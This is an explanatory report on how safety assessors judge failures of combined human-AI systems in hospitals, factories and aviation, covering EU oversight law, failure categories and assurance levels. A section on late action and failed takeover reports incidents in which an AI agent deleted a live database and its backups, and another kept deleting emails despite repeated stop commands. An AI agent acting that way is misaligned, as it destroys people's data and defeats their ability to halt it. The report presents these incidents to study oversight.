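# Human oversight of high-risk AI in manufacturing, aviation and healthcare: how failures are assessed

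## What a joint human-AI system is and why severity comes first

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Manufacturers, aviation companies and hospitals rely on it where a wrong output could injure or kill someone. The AI, the people who use or oversee it, and the procedures that link them form a joint human-AI system, which a safety assessor examines as one unit. The assessor may work for the company that makes the AI, an independent certification body or a regulator.

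An assessment of an AI failure has to cover the whole human-AI system, including the people who use the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software that looks for bleeding on CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a score for the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan and the tool's marks, then decides on treatment. Suppose the tool misses a bleed. A radiologist with time to read the scan properly may still find it, in which case the miss is only logged. A radiologist at the end of a long list, who has come to trust unmarked scans, may overlook it, and the patient may die. The software's output is the same in both cases, so testing the software alone cannot explain the difference in outcome.

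### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here, it is a bleed that the tool has left unmarked. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, which for an untreated bleed inside the skull means death or lasting disability. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs. Risk combines likelihood with severity, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines it the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

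A safeguard is anything that can prevent the hazard from causing harm, such as the radiologist's own reading of the scan or a second reading by a colleague. Assurance is the evidence that justifies confidence in the system, and the assurance level is the grade of rigour and evidence the assessor requires.

In a factory, the AI might be a camera system that slows a robot arm when somebody steps within its reach. The hazard is an arm moving at full speed beside a worker, and the harm is a crushed limb or death. Likelihood depends on how often people step within reach and how often the system fails to detect them. Safeguards include a fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened, and an emergency stop button, though the button helps only if someone reaches it in time. Assurance would include tests in poor light and with workers of different builds and in different clothing.

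An example from aviation is a tool that suggests headings to an air traffic controller. The hazard is two aircraft on converging paths, and the worst outcome is a collision that kills hundreds of people, even if this is very rare. Safeguards include the controller's own check and the collision-warning equipment on board the aircraft. Simulator trials with working controllers would be part of the assurance.

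### Why severity comes before likelihood

Safety engineers first identify the worst credible consequence of a wrong output, and its severity determines how rigorous the design, testing and documentation must be. They then ask how often the system errs. A tool that almost never errs can therefore need more scrutiny than one that errs daily, if its errors could cause more serious harm.

The claim that the tool "almost never" errs depends on its error rate, which is part of what the assurance work has to establish. If a developer could get a lighter assessment by citing a low estimated rate, weak evidence would justify collecting even weaker evidence. Severity can be judged without this circularity, because anyone who knows what the tool is for can work out that a missed haemorrhage may kill before the tool has read any scans.

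Showing that a failure rate is low also takes many trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a standard statistical rule of thumb supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a dangerous failure to support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, and about three million to support a claim of fewer than one in a million. These cases count only if they resemble those the tool will handle in use, and only while the tool and its surroundings stay the same.

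With a human in the loop the estimate gets harder still. For a patient who has a bleed, the chance of harm is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(tool misses) × P(radiologist misses, given that the tool missed) × P(injury, given that both missed)

In an invented example, an AI tool misses 5% of 500 patients with a bleed, or 25 people. If the radiologist overlooks 4% of those 25, one patient goes undiagnosed. If the missing flag falsely reassures the radiologist, who then overlooks 40%, ten patients go undiagnosed. The tool's error rate and the severity of a missed bleed are the same in both cases, but the radiologist misses more of the bleeds that the tool missed. That rate reflects dependence, the degree to which a human is more likely to err when the AI has erred. Developers seldom have a good estimate of this rate before the tool goes into use.

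Severity is still an incomplete measure. Deciding which outcome is the "worst credible" one takes judgement, because almost any software fault can be linked to a death through some chain of events, and an assessor who accepts every such chain will demand the highest rigour everywhere. Ranking by the single worst outcome can also hide small, frequent harms. For example, a head-CT tool that raises false alarms all day sends patients for unnecessary procedures and delays other readings, and the total harm may be large.

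Likelihood therefore matters again when someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) treats probability and severity as the two components of risk. It requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels, so each provider has to argue for its own threshold.

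### What counts as human oversight

A provider that wants to count a person as a safeguard needs to say what that person is supposed to do. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it.

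The word "deliberate" excludes oversight that happens by luck. If a colleague happens to glance at the screen and spots the bleed, nobody assigned or trained them to do so, and an assessor cannot count on it happening again. The definition also allows oversight to be distributed across several people and organisations. Its most demanding requirement is that effectiveness be measured by the reduction in how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A hospital that has only named a senior radiologist as overseer has not yet shown such a reduction.

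Oversight can reduce harm in three forms, which Gaube and colleagues rank from least to most demanding:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The head-CT tool might reject a scan blurred by movement, and the radiologist then reads it unaided. The person needs a current grasp of the situation to take over safely.
- Error detection means that a person notices inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this overseer can recognise it, and whether the available intervention works.
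- Synergy means that a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where human and AI together outperform either one. Oversight at this level must also limit the harm that people do by overriding a correct output.

Skill in handling one kind of failure does not carry over to another. A radiologist who steps in promptly when the tool crashes may still accept a wrong answer that it reports with high confidence, because a wrong answer, unlike a crash, looks like any other result.

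The framework separates the task from its oversight. In the head-CT case, the task layer consists of the diagnosis, the tool, the doctors who use it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer consists of a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance, and the time and communication channels available to them. One person can fill several roles. For example, the radiologist at the screen uses the tool and also oversees it when correcting it.

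Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides a single output before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight addresses patterns across many cases and leads to retraining, redesign or changes to how people work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. They describe this third layer as real-time monitoring, which seems inconsistent with their example of a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. Only real-time oversight can help the patient being treated now, so a hospital with excellent monthly audits but rushed radiologists protects future patients better than current ones.

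The researchers tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. That finding is useful, but the exercise tested whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced harm. The researchers also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

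### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

EU law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out.

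The overseers must be in a position to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

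The article places a modest duty on providers regarding automation bias. They must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but awareness does not guarantee that overseers will resist it. The article also sets no minimum success rate for catching errors. Its only fixed rule on the number of people requires separate confirmation by at least two competent persons. That rule applies to remote biometric identification, so a single reader can miss a haemorrhage without breaching it.

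Lawmakers also considered oversight especially important for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This fits an old rule of product safety, which is to remove the hazard by design if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on people's care last.

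### When the rules apply, and to which machines

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, with the last rules following a year later. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, listed in Annex I. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

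A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An assessor in 2029 may well encounter a head-CT tool to which Article 14 does not apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

How Article 14 applies to a sector depends on which of the two sections of Annex I covers it. Medical devices are in Section A, where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The body that assesses a device checks these requirements as part of the ordinary medical-device procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit overlapping duties. It may limit them only if the sector's own law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. These limits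 can apply to Article 14.

The European Union has moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in a factory machine. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes a camera that only checks the finish on a car door, which is quality control, but includes one that slows a robot arm to protect workers. It also includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it.

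Civil aviation was in Section B from the start. Article 108 of the AI Act applies through the EU's basic aviation regulation, the law that governs the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, without interfering with the sector's existing certification and enforcement. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. "Take into account" is looser than the wording for machinery, where the Commission must ensure that the new rules reflect the requirements. What oversight means in practice for aircraft therefore depends on the aviation rules adopted under EASA.

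Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the July changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She has a point about the dates, since postponing them leaves the substance of Article 14 unchanged. Her view is harder to defend for machinery, whose makers will now have to comply with a different law.

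### The missing standards

The extra time is mostly for technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

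One standard, EN 18286, has been in legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own work, and is not specific to any sector.

The standard that matters most for overseers is still a draft. The contents list in the German standards institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on the time a person has to react, on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias. The testing clause would require more of providers than the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 mentions. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

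On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in how the bodies drafting EU standards for AI work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until a harmonised oversight standard exists, a provider that wants to show compliance with Article 14 must do so with its own evidence.

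## Deciding what counts as a failure of the human and the AI together

A provider has to decide which events count as failures before it can show that its oversight works. This depends on whether the system being assessed includes the human as well as the software. An assessor who looks only at the software will count every bleed that the head-CT tool leaves unmarked as a failure, while one who includes the radiologist will also consider what the radiologist did next.

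### Drawing the boundary

Treating a person and a machine as one unit comes from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of human factors research that began around 1980. Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering* describes it as partly a response to failures in newly computerised industries, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The field's originators, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, call the unit a joint cognitive system. A cognitive system is anything that can control what it does by adjusting its behaviour based on experience. A radiologist is a cognitive system, and together with the CT tool forms a joint one.

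Baxter explains that the boundary depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis. Two assessors can therefore draw it differently without either being wrong, but each should write it down before looking at any incidents. Otherwise, they could too easily redraw it afterwards to exclude an awkward event. For a safety assessment, a sensible boundary includes everything the provider relies on to stop an AI error from hurting someone.

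In the head-CT case, Gaube and colleagues list three risks of the task: missed findings, delayed diagnoses and unnecessary medical interventions. Delay is on that list, so the time available has to be inside the boundary too. Suppose that the hospital has three rules. The radiologist on duty reads the whole scan before looking at the tool's marks. A second radiologist rereads every scan reported as clear before the patient goes home. A senior radiologist audits a sample of reports each month. The boundary then looks like this:

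| Element | In the head-CT case | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an acute bleed and report it in time for treatment | The hospital starts using the tool on children, whom the maker never tested it on |
| AI | The tool, including the score at which it marks a region | An update changes that score |
| Users | The radiologist or emergency doctor | A new doctor takes "unmarked" to mean "normal" |
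| Overseers | The second reader, the auditor and the clinical safety officer | The second reader sees the first report and only skims the scan |
| Procedures | The reading order, the second reading and the image archive | The marks reach the archive after the radiologist has signed the report |
| Time available | The minutes before delay makes the injury worse | A correct report arrives too late to help |

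In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 projects on AI and autonomous technology, including seven in health and social care, two in manufacturing and two in aviation. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff to find out how people, tasks, tools, the organisation and the surroundings affected one another. In hindsight, Preston and colleagues believe many of the other projects would have benefited from doing the same, but they did not measure whether the extra work improved safety.

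A boundary can also be too wide. If it includes everyone who might happen to notice a problem, almost any lucky escape will look like the system working as intended.

### Four combinations of AI output and human decision

Once the boundary is set, the assessor can compare the AI's output with the final human decision. The assessor also needs to check both against a more reliable reference, such as a follow-up scan or the agreed reading of several experts.

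| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI output right | The work went as planned | Someone overrode a correct output: possible joint failure |
| AI output wrong | Someone caught the error: no joint failure | The error got through: joint failure |

When an AI tool misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it, the AI has failed but the joint system has not, because the radiologist is there to catch such errors. The developer should still count the miss, because a radiologist who must correct the tool fifty times a day has less attention for other patients. But if an assessor counted every caught error as a joint failure, a hospital whose radiologists find the missed bleeds would score the same as one whose radiologists don't.

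Overriding a correct output is easier to overlook. The tool marks a real bleed, the radiologist mistakes the mark for a scan artefact, and the patient goes home. In a factory, a worker may decide that a camera has stopped the robot arm for no reason and restart the arm while a colleague is still inside the fence. The AI was correct in both cases, but the joint system failed unless a later step corrects the mistake, which is why the table calls this a possible failure. If the second reader spots the bleed before the patient leaves, the hospital's plan has worked.

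When a person has the last word, a human-AI workflow can fail because the person dismisses a correct warning. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) leaves this case out when it describes a workflow as failing only if the human and the AI both miss the same hazard. That description holds for an alarm that people always act on. In one of the paper's worked examples, a person who finds 80% of hazards works with an AI that finds 70%, leaving 6% undetected. This figure assumes that their errors are independent and that the person heeds every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people's willingness to act on the AI's warnings.

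The table suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed. It works less well if the question is where the bleed is, because a radiologist can reject the tool's wrong location and choose another wrong one. A more serious limit is that the top left box contains two kinds of event that look identical in the records. Either the radiologist read the scan and agreed with the tool, or the radiologist clicked "accept" without reading it and the tool happened to be right.

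### Why the standards speak of "use error"

Medical-device regulators use the term "use error" rather than simply attributing a wrong human decision to "human error". *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. The result must also be one that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that did or could lead to harm.

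A radiologist might skim a scan and report it clear because the tool has marked nothing, when the patient has a bleed. This is a use error because the manufacturer expected a full reading, the radiologist expected a healthy patient, the tool's miss contributed but was not the only cause, and the patient could have died. If the manufacturer had sold the tool to clear scans with no human reading, the same missed bleed would be a device failure, because nobody would have departed from what the manufacturer expected.

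The classification therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer says it expects of users, and an assessor should check whether that is realistic. A company that expects users to read 150 scans per shift carefully and independently can classify many failures caused by a weakness in its product as use errors.

The definition does not require the user to have been careless. FDA traces use-related hazards to causes such as devices that demand more than users can manage, surroundings that impair users, and bad habits that the manufacturer foresaw and could have designed against. It also advises manufacturers to decide which use errors to design out based on severity rather than probability.

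The international usability standard for medical devices, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2020), similarly counts use errors as part of normal use, alongside correct use. Use is abnormal only if it is deliberate and the manufacturer could not reasonably do more about it through the design of the user interface, as with sabotage. A radiologist who knowingly skips readings to get through the list is acting deliberately, but the manufacturer could hide the tool's marks until the radiologist has entered a reading. If that change is reasonable, the shortcut is not abnormal use and remains the manufacturer's responsibility.

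The FDA published the 2026 edition of its guidance in August. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, describes it as an update rather than a rewrite, with terms closer to the international standards. The consultancy reports changes to the definitions of "abnormal use", "task" and other terms, but mentions no change to "use error".

Use errors can be errors of commission, meaning wrong or unnecessary actions, or errors of omission, meaning failures to act. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) credits the distinction to Swain, an early researcher on human reliability. For example, dismissing a correct mark is an error of commission, and leaving part of a scan unread is an error of omission. Hospital records tend to show errors of commission better, because an override leaves an entry and an unread image usually does not.

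### Late action, failed handover and use outside the domain

A correct decision can still come too late. A person needs enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before harm occurs. If a robot arm is moving at one metre per second towards a worker's hand half a metre away, there is half a second for all of this, so even an alert colleague with an emergency stop button is not a safeguard. An air traffic controller may have minutes to correct a bad heading, but only if the screen shows the conflict early enough.

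*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, distinguishes late action, where people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, from failed takeover, where people tried to take control and could not. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Assessors need to distinguish these cases because the remedies differ. The first user needed a delay or an approval step before the deletion, and the second needed a stop command that worked. Most of the paper's examples involve chatbots and coding tools, so they illustrate how such failures happen but don't show how often they happen in hospitals or control rooms.

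Handover can also fail without anyone trying to take control. Suppose the head-CT tool correctly rejects a blurred scan, but the notice goes to a worklist that nobody opens at night, so the patient is left waiting. Neither the tool's answer nor the radiologist's decision was wrong, so the case does not appear in the table of four combinations. Lundberg proposes the Joint Control Framework, a method for analysing episodes like this, in which control may pass between people and machines.

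A system may also be used outside its operational domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. Its performance can change sharply outside those conditions. Preston and colleagues cite research on classifying skin lesions in which an AI was more accurate than clinicians on images like those in its training data, but much less accurate on images unlike them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends asking, for each interaction, whether the user intends to use the output as the designer intended, and sorts the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse.

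If a hospital runs the adult CT tool on a child, a correct result does not show that the practice is safe, because the evidence for the tool covers only adults. The manufacturer cannot always dismiss such use as the hospital's mistake. The international risk-management standard for medical devices, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, requires manufacturers to document misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", intentional or not. It seems predictable that an emergency department would use the adult tool on a sick child if it had no children's version.

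### Latent failure

A latent failure is human oversight that would miss an error if one occurred but has not yet led to harm. An example is a radiologist clicking "accept" on scans without reading them. As long as the tool is right, the radiologist's decisions are also right, and the monthly figures look excellent.

Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had routinely used Autopilot for months before he crashed. During 37 minutes of his last journey, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. Hands on the wheel are only a rough sign of attention, but his oversight had probably lapsed long before the crash. An assessor who counted only accidents as failures would have recorded his earlier trips as successes.

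Assessors can look for latent failures in advance, unlike active failures, which are unpredictable. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error* makes this point about latent conditions in general. Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for oversight that can serve as a checklist. Overseers need the right information, and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to step in, and a feasible way to do so. If the second reader at the hospital cannot open the original images from home, for example, the second reading is a latent failure from the first day of the rota.

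### Four tests of a meaningful failure

Assessors cannot investigate every missed mark and late report with equal care, so they need a threshold. Four tests are in use or follow from the ideas above, and they give conflicting results.

Under the harm test, a failure is meaningful if somebody got hurt. Wang and colleagues use roughly this test. They define a failure as a breakdown with negative consequences for people, and excluded 52 candidate incidents in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That makes sense for a study of public incident records, but an assessor who used the test would learn only from cases in which patients were injured, and which cases those are depends a lot on luck. If two radiologists misread identical scans and one patient's bleed stops by itself while the other patient is harmed, only the second misreading counts as a meaningful failure.

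Under the safeguard test, an event counts as a failure if the error got past the planned safeguards, whether or not harm followed, so near misses are included. The test's weakness is that the provider writes the list of safeguards, and could list so many weak ones that no error would ever count as having passed them all. The test works only if the assessor ignores safeguards that could not have stopped the error, such as a monthly audit when the patient goes home that night.

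Under a comparison test, the human and AI have failed together if they did worse than one of them would have done alone. Assessors need to specify which one, because a radiologist using the tool may do worse than the tool alone but better than a radiologist without it, which is what the hospital had before. The comparison is nearly impossible to make for a single event, because nobody knows what the same person would have decided without the tool. It is better suited to trials with many scans, though even there a pair that does better than either the human or the AI alone may still miss too many bleeds.

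The control test comes from Hollnagel and Woods's work on joint cognitive systems, which centers on whether the system stays in control of what it is doing. To apply it to safety, assessors ask whether anyone inside the boundary understood the situation and could still change its course. An air traffic controller who has followed a tool's headings for ten minutes without knowing where the aircraft are going has lost control, even if the aircraft stay miles apart. The other tests would not reliably detect this. But control is a matter of degree and leaves few traces in a log, so two careful assessors could easily disagree about it.

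### One near miss, four verdicts

At three in the morning a man arrives at the hospital after a fall. The tool does not mark a thin bleed on his scan. The radiologist, near the end of a long list, reports the scan as clear. The second reader is busy with another emergency, and the ward prepares to discharge him without a second reading. A nurse whose job does not include checking scans notices that the patient has become drowsy and asks the radiologist to look again. The radiologist finds the bleed, surgeons operate and the man recovers fully.

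| Test | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No failure | The patient recovered fully |
| Safeguard | Failure | The first reading missed the bleed and the second never took place |
| Comparison | Unclear | Nobody knows whether the radiologist would have found the bleed without the tool |
| Control | Depends on the boundary | With the nurse inside it, the system noticed its mistake and recovered; with the nurse outside it, control was lost |

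The disagreement over the nurse shows why the assessor has to fix the boundary early. Otherwise, a hospital that wants to call this case a success can include the nurse after the event, even though nobody had told the nurses to watch for missed bleeds. On another night, the patient might have left the hospital before he became drowsy. If the hospital wants credit for such observations, it can make them a procedure, train the nurses and check that the procedure works.

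The most usable threshold combines the harm and safeguard tests. A meaningful failure is a lapse of the human and AI together that causes harm or leaves no planned safeguard between the error and the harm. The night-time case qualifies, but it would not have if the second reader had found the bleed before discharge. The hospital should still log such a case, and separate rules determine what it must report to regulators. The comparison test remains useful for judging results across many patients, and the control test for finding latent failures, but neither is clear enough to decide on its own whether a particular case counts.

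This threshold applies equally to a near miss and a death, but only to determine what to investigate. The obligations of the hospital or provider after that can still depend on how bad the outcome was or could have been.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Accuracy, the figure that sellers of AI tools most like to quote, is the share of decisions that are right. It weighs every mistake equally. If 500 of 10,000 patients have a bleed, a tool that labels every scan clear is 95% accurate even though it misses every bleed.

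The problem remains when the figure covers the final decisions of the doctors and the tool together. In an invented example, two hospitals each make 200 wrong decisions about 10,000 patients. One in four missed bleeds leads to death or serious injury, and one in 20 false alarms does so through unnecessary or withheld treatment.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | 20 | 160 |
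| False alarms that doctors act on | 180 | 40 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 98% | 98% |
| Deaths and serious injuries from missed bleeds | 5 | 40 |
| Deaths and serious injuries from false alarms | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 42 |

Hospital B harms three times as many patients as Hospital A at the same accuracy, so the harm depends heavily on the setting. At Hospital A, most of the harm comes from false alarms. Radpour calls a false positive "operational friction" and a false negative "a systemic catastrophe". That is fair for a laboratory assistant that warns about static electricity, because a needless warning takes a minute or two. It fits a hospital less well, because a doctor who wrongly believes that a stroke patient is bleeding may withhold the drug that would have dissolved the clot.

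Even a count of missed bleeds does not show what happened after each miss. Twenty misses that a second reader corrects within the hour do less damage than five that nobody finds. Radpour makes a similar objection to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models identify laboratory hazards. Its developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because they did not score above 70%. But a model that finds 60% of hazards could make a laboratory safer if those are the ones its staff overlook, and one that finds 95% could make it more dangerous if the staff stop looking for the rest.

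## Setting the assurance level in aviation

After deciding what counts as a failure, an assessor must decide how much evidence to require that failures will be rare enough. Aviation has the most formal method for this. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, judge how bad each failure would be, set a limit on how often it may happen, and assign a level of rigour to the development work. They devised the method for conventional aircraft systems, and it is hard to apply to AI mainly at the last step, when they assign the level of rigour.

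### From hazard to level

Setting the assurance level starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, such as showing the pilots whether the wings are level, and ask what would happen if it stopped or gave a wrong result, leaving the causes for later. Each answer is a failure condition, and one function can have several that differ greatly in severity. The crew can use another display if one pilot's goes blank, but if both pilots' displays show the same false picture in cloud, the crew may lose control of the aircraft without knowing that anything is wrong.

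The engineers then assign each failure condition to a severity class. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance AMC 25.1309 gives the classes and the probability targets, and the industry standard SAE ARP4754B links the classes to development assurance levels:

| Severity class | Typical effect | Target: average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
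| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Failures with no effect on safety get level E, which has no requirements. For minor failures, the target is only a reference, and manufacturers do not have to prove by calculation that they meet it. A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely.

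The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Historically, large aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators guessed that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one occurrence per billion flight hours for each condition. The target is strict. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so a failure condition that exactly meets the target has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

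The classes already depend on a judgement about the crew, because a failure they can easily handle counts as less severe. An optimistic judgement can therefore lower the class, as it did for the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

The table has both a probability and a level because they deal with different kinds of failure. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out from the record of past pumps. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it causes a failure every time the triggering conditions arise. Nobody has a sound way to calculate how many mistakes remain, so the level sets how thoroughly developers must look for them. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must meet 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At level C, their tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must also produce every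 outcome of each decision in the code, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself. Level A means only that the developers did the most thorough work the standard describes, though it is often misread as a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

Redundancy can lower the assurance level a system needs. If a catastrophic failure requires two independently developed systems to fail together, ARP4754B allows the manufacturer to develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other at level C. This makes redundancy attractive for components that are hard to assure, such as neural networks.

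### The levels used in air traffic control

Air traffic control has separate scales for its software. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation, defines software assurance levels (SWAL) from 1, the strictest, to 4 in its guideline ED-153. Another standard, ED-109A, has six assurance levels, AL 1 to AL 6.

Ground software needs its own method because it does not control an aircraft directly. If a controller's screen shows a wrong figure, the controller, a second controller in many centres, two flight crews and the warning equipment on board can still prevent a collision. ED-153 therefore has assessors judge both how severe the effect of a software failure would be and how likely the failure is to lead to that effect once it has happened. Severity ranges from class 1, an accident, and class 2, a serious incident, down to no immediate effect. If an accident is a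 very possible result of the failure, the software gets SWAL 1. If it is possible, the level is SWAL 2, if very unlikely SWAL 3, and if extremely unlikely SWAL 4.

The assurance level depends partly on how well the controller is expected to perform, but not on the software's own error rate. An assessor who writes "very unlikely" may mean that the controller will almost certainly notice the failure. In that case the assessor has given credit for human oversight, perhaps without any evidence about controllers.

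### Who makes the decision

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA defined three levels and split each of them in two:

| AI level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers, analyses and presents information | Decides and acts |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
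| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
| 2B: collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can help to redivide the work as events unfold | Oversees and can override at any time |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely and steps in if needed |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing during the operation |

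Levels 1 and 2 differ in who implements a decision. At Level 1 the person takes every action, while at Level 2 the AI can select and carry out an action by itself, and the person has to notice and stop it if it is wrong. Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the person keeps full oversight. At Level 2 the person does, and remains accountable for the operation. EASA considers that Level 3 may require new rules on accountability. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision.

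An AI tool classified at a low level can still be used for serious work. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language model that drafts hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. The paper places the tool at Level 1A because safety analysts review, classify and accept each scenario before it enters any certification document. This classification is formally correct, but it reflects only the analysts' authority. It does not measure how carefully they review each scenario, and their attention may decline after dozens of reviews in a day.

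The AI level and the severity class measure different things. An AI that adjusts the cabin lighting with nobody watching would be at Level 3B, yet its failure might have no effect on safety. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and wings to find the centre line of the runway after touchdown. The autopilot then steers the aircraft towards it. The paper assumes development assurance level A and considers two versions, one at Level 2 in which a person can override the autopilot and one at Level 3B with no human involved, and the same failure could wreck the aircraft in either version.

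EASA requires every applicant to analyse the application's safety, security and ethics in full. Beyond that, severity mainly determines how rigorous the evidence about the AI must be, while authority determines what the applicant must show about the human role. For a Level 1B tool, for example, the applicant must show that users can understand a recommendation in time to judge it. At Level 2, the applicant must also show that users can take over.

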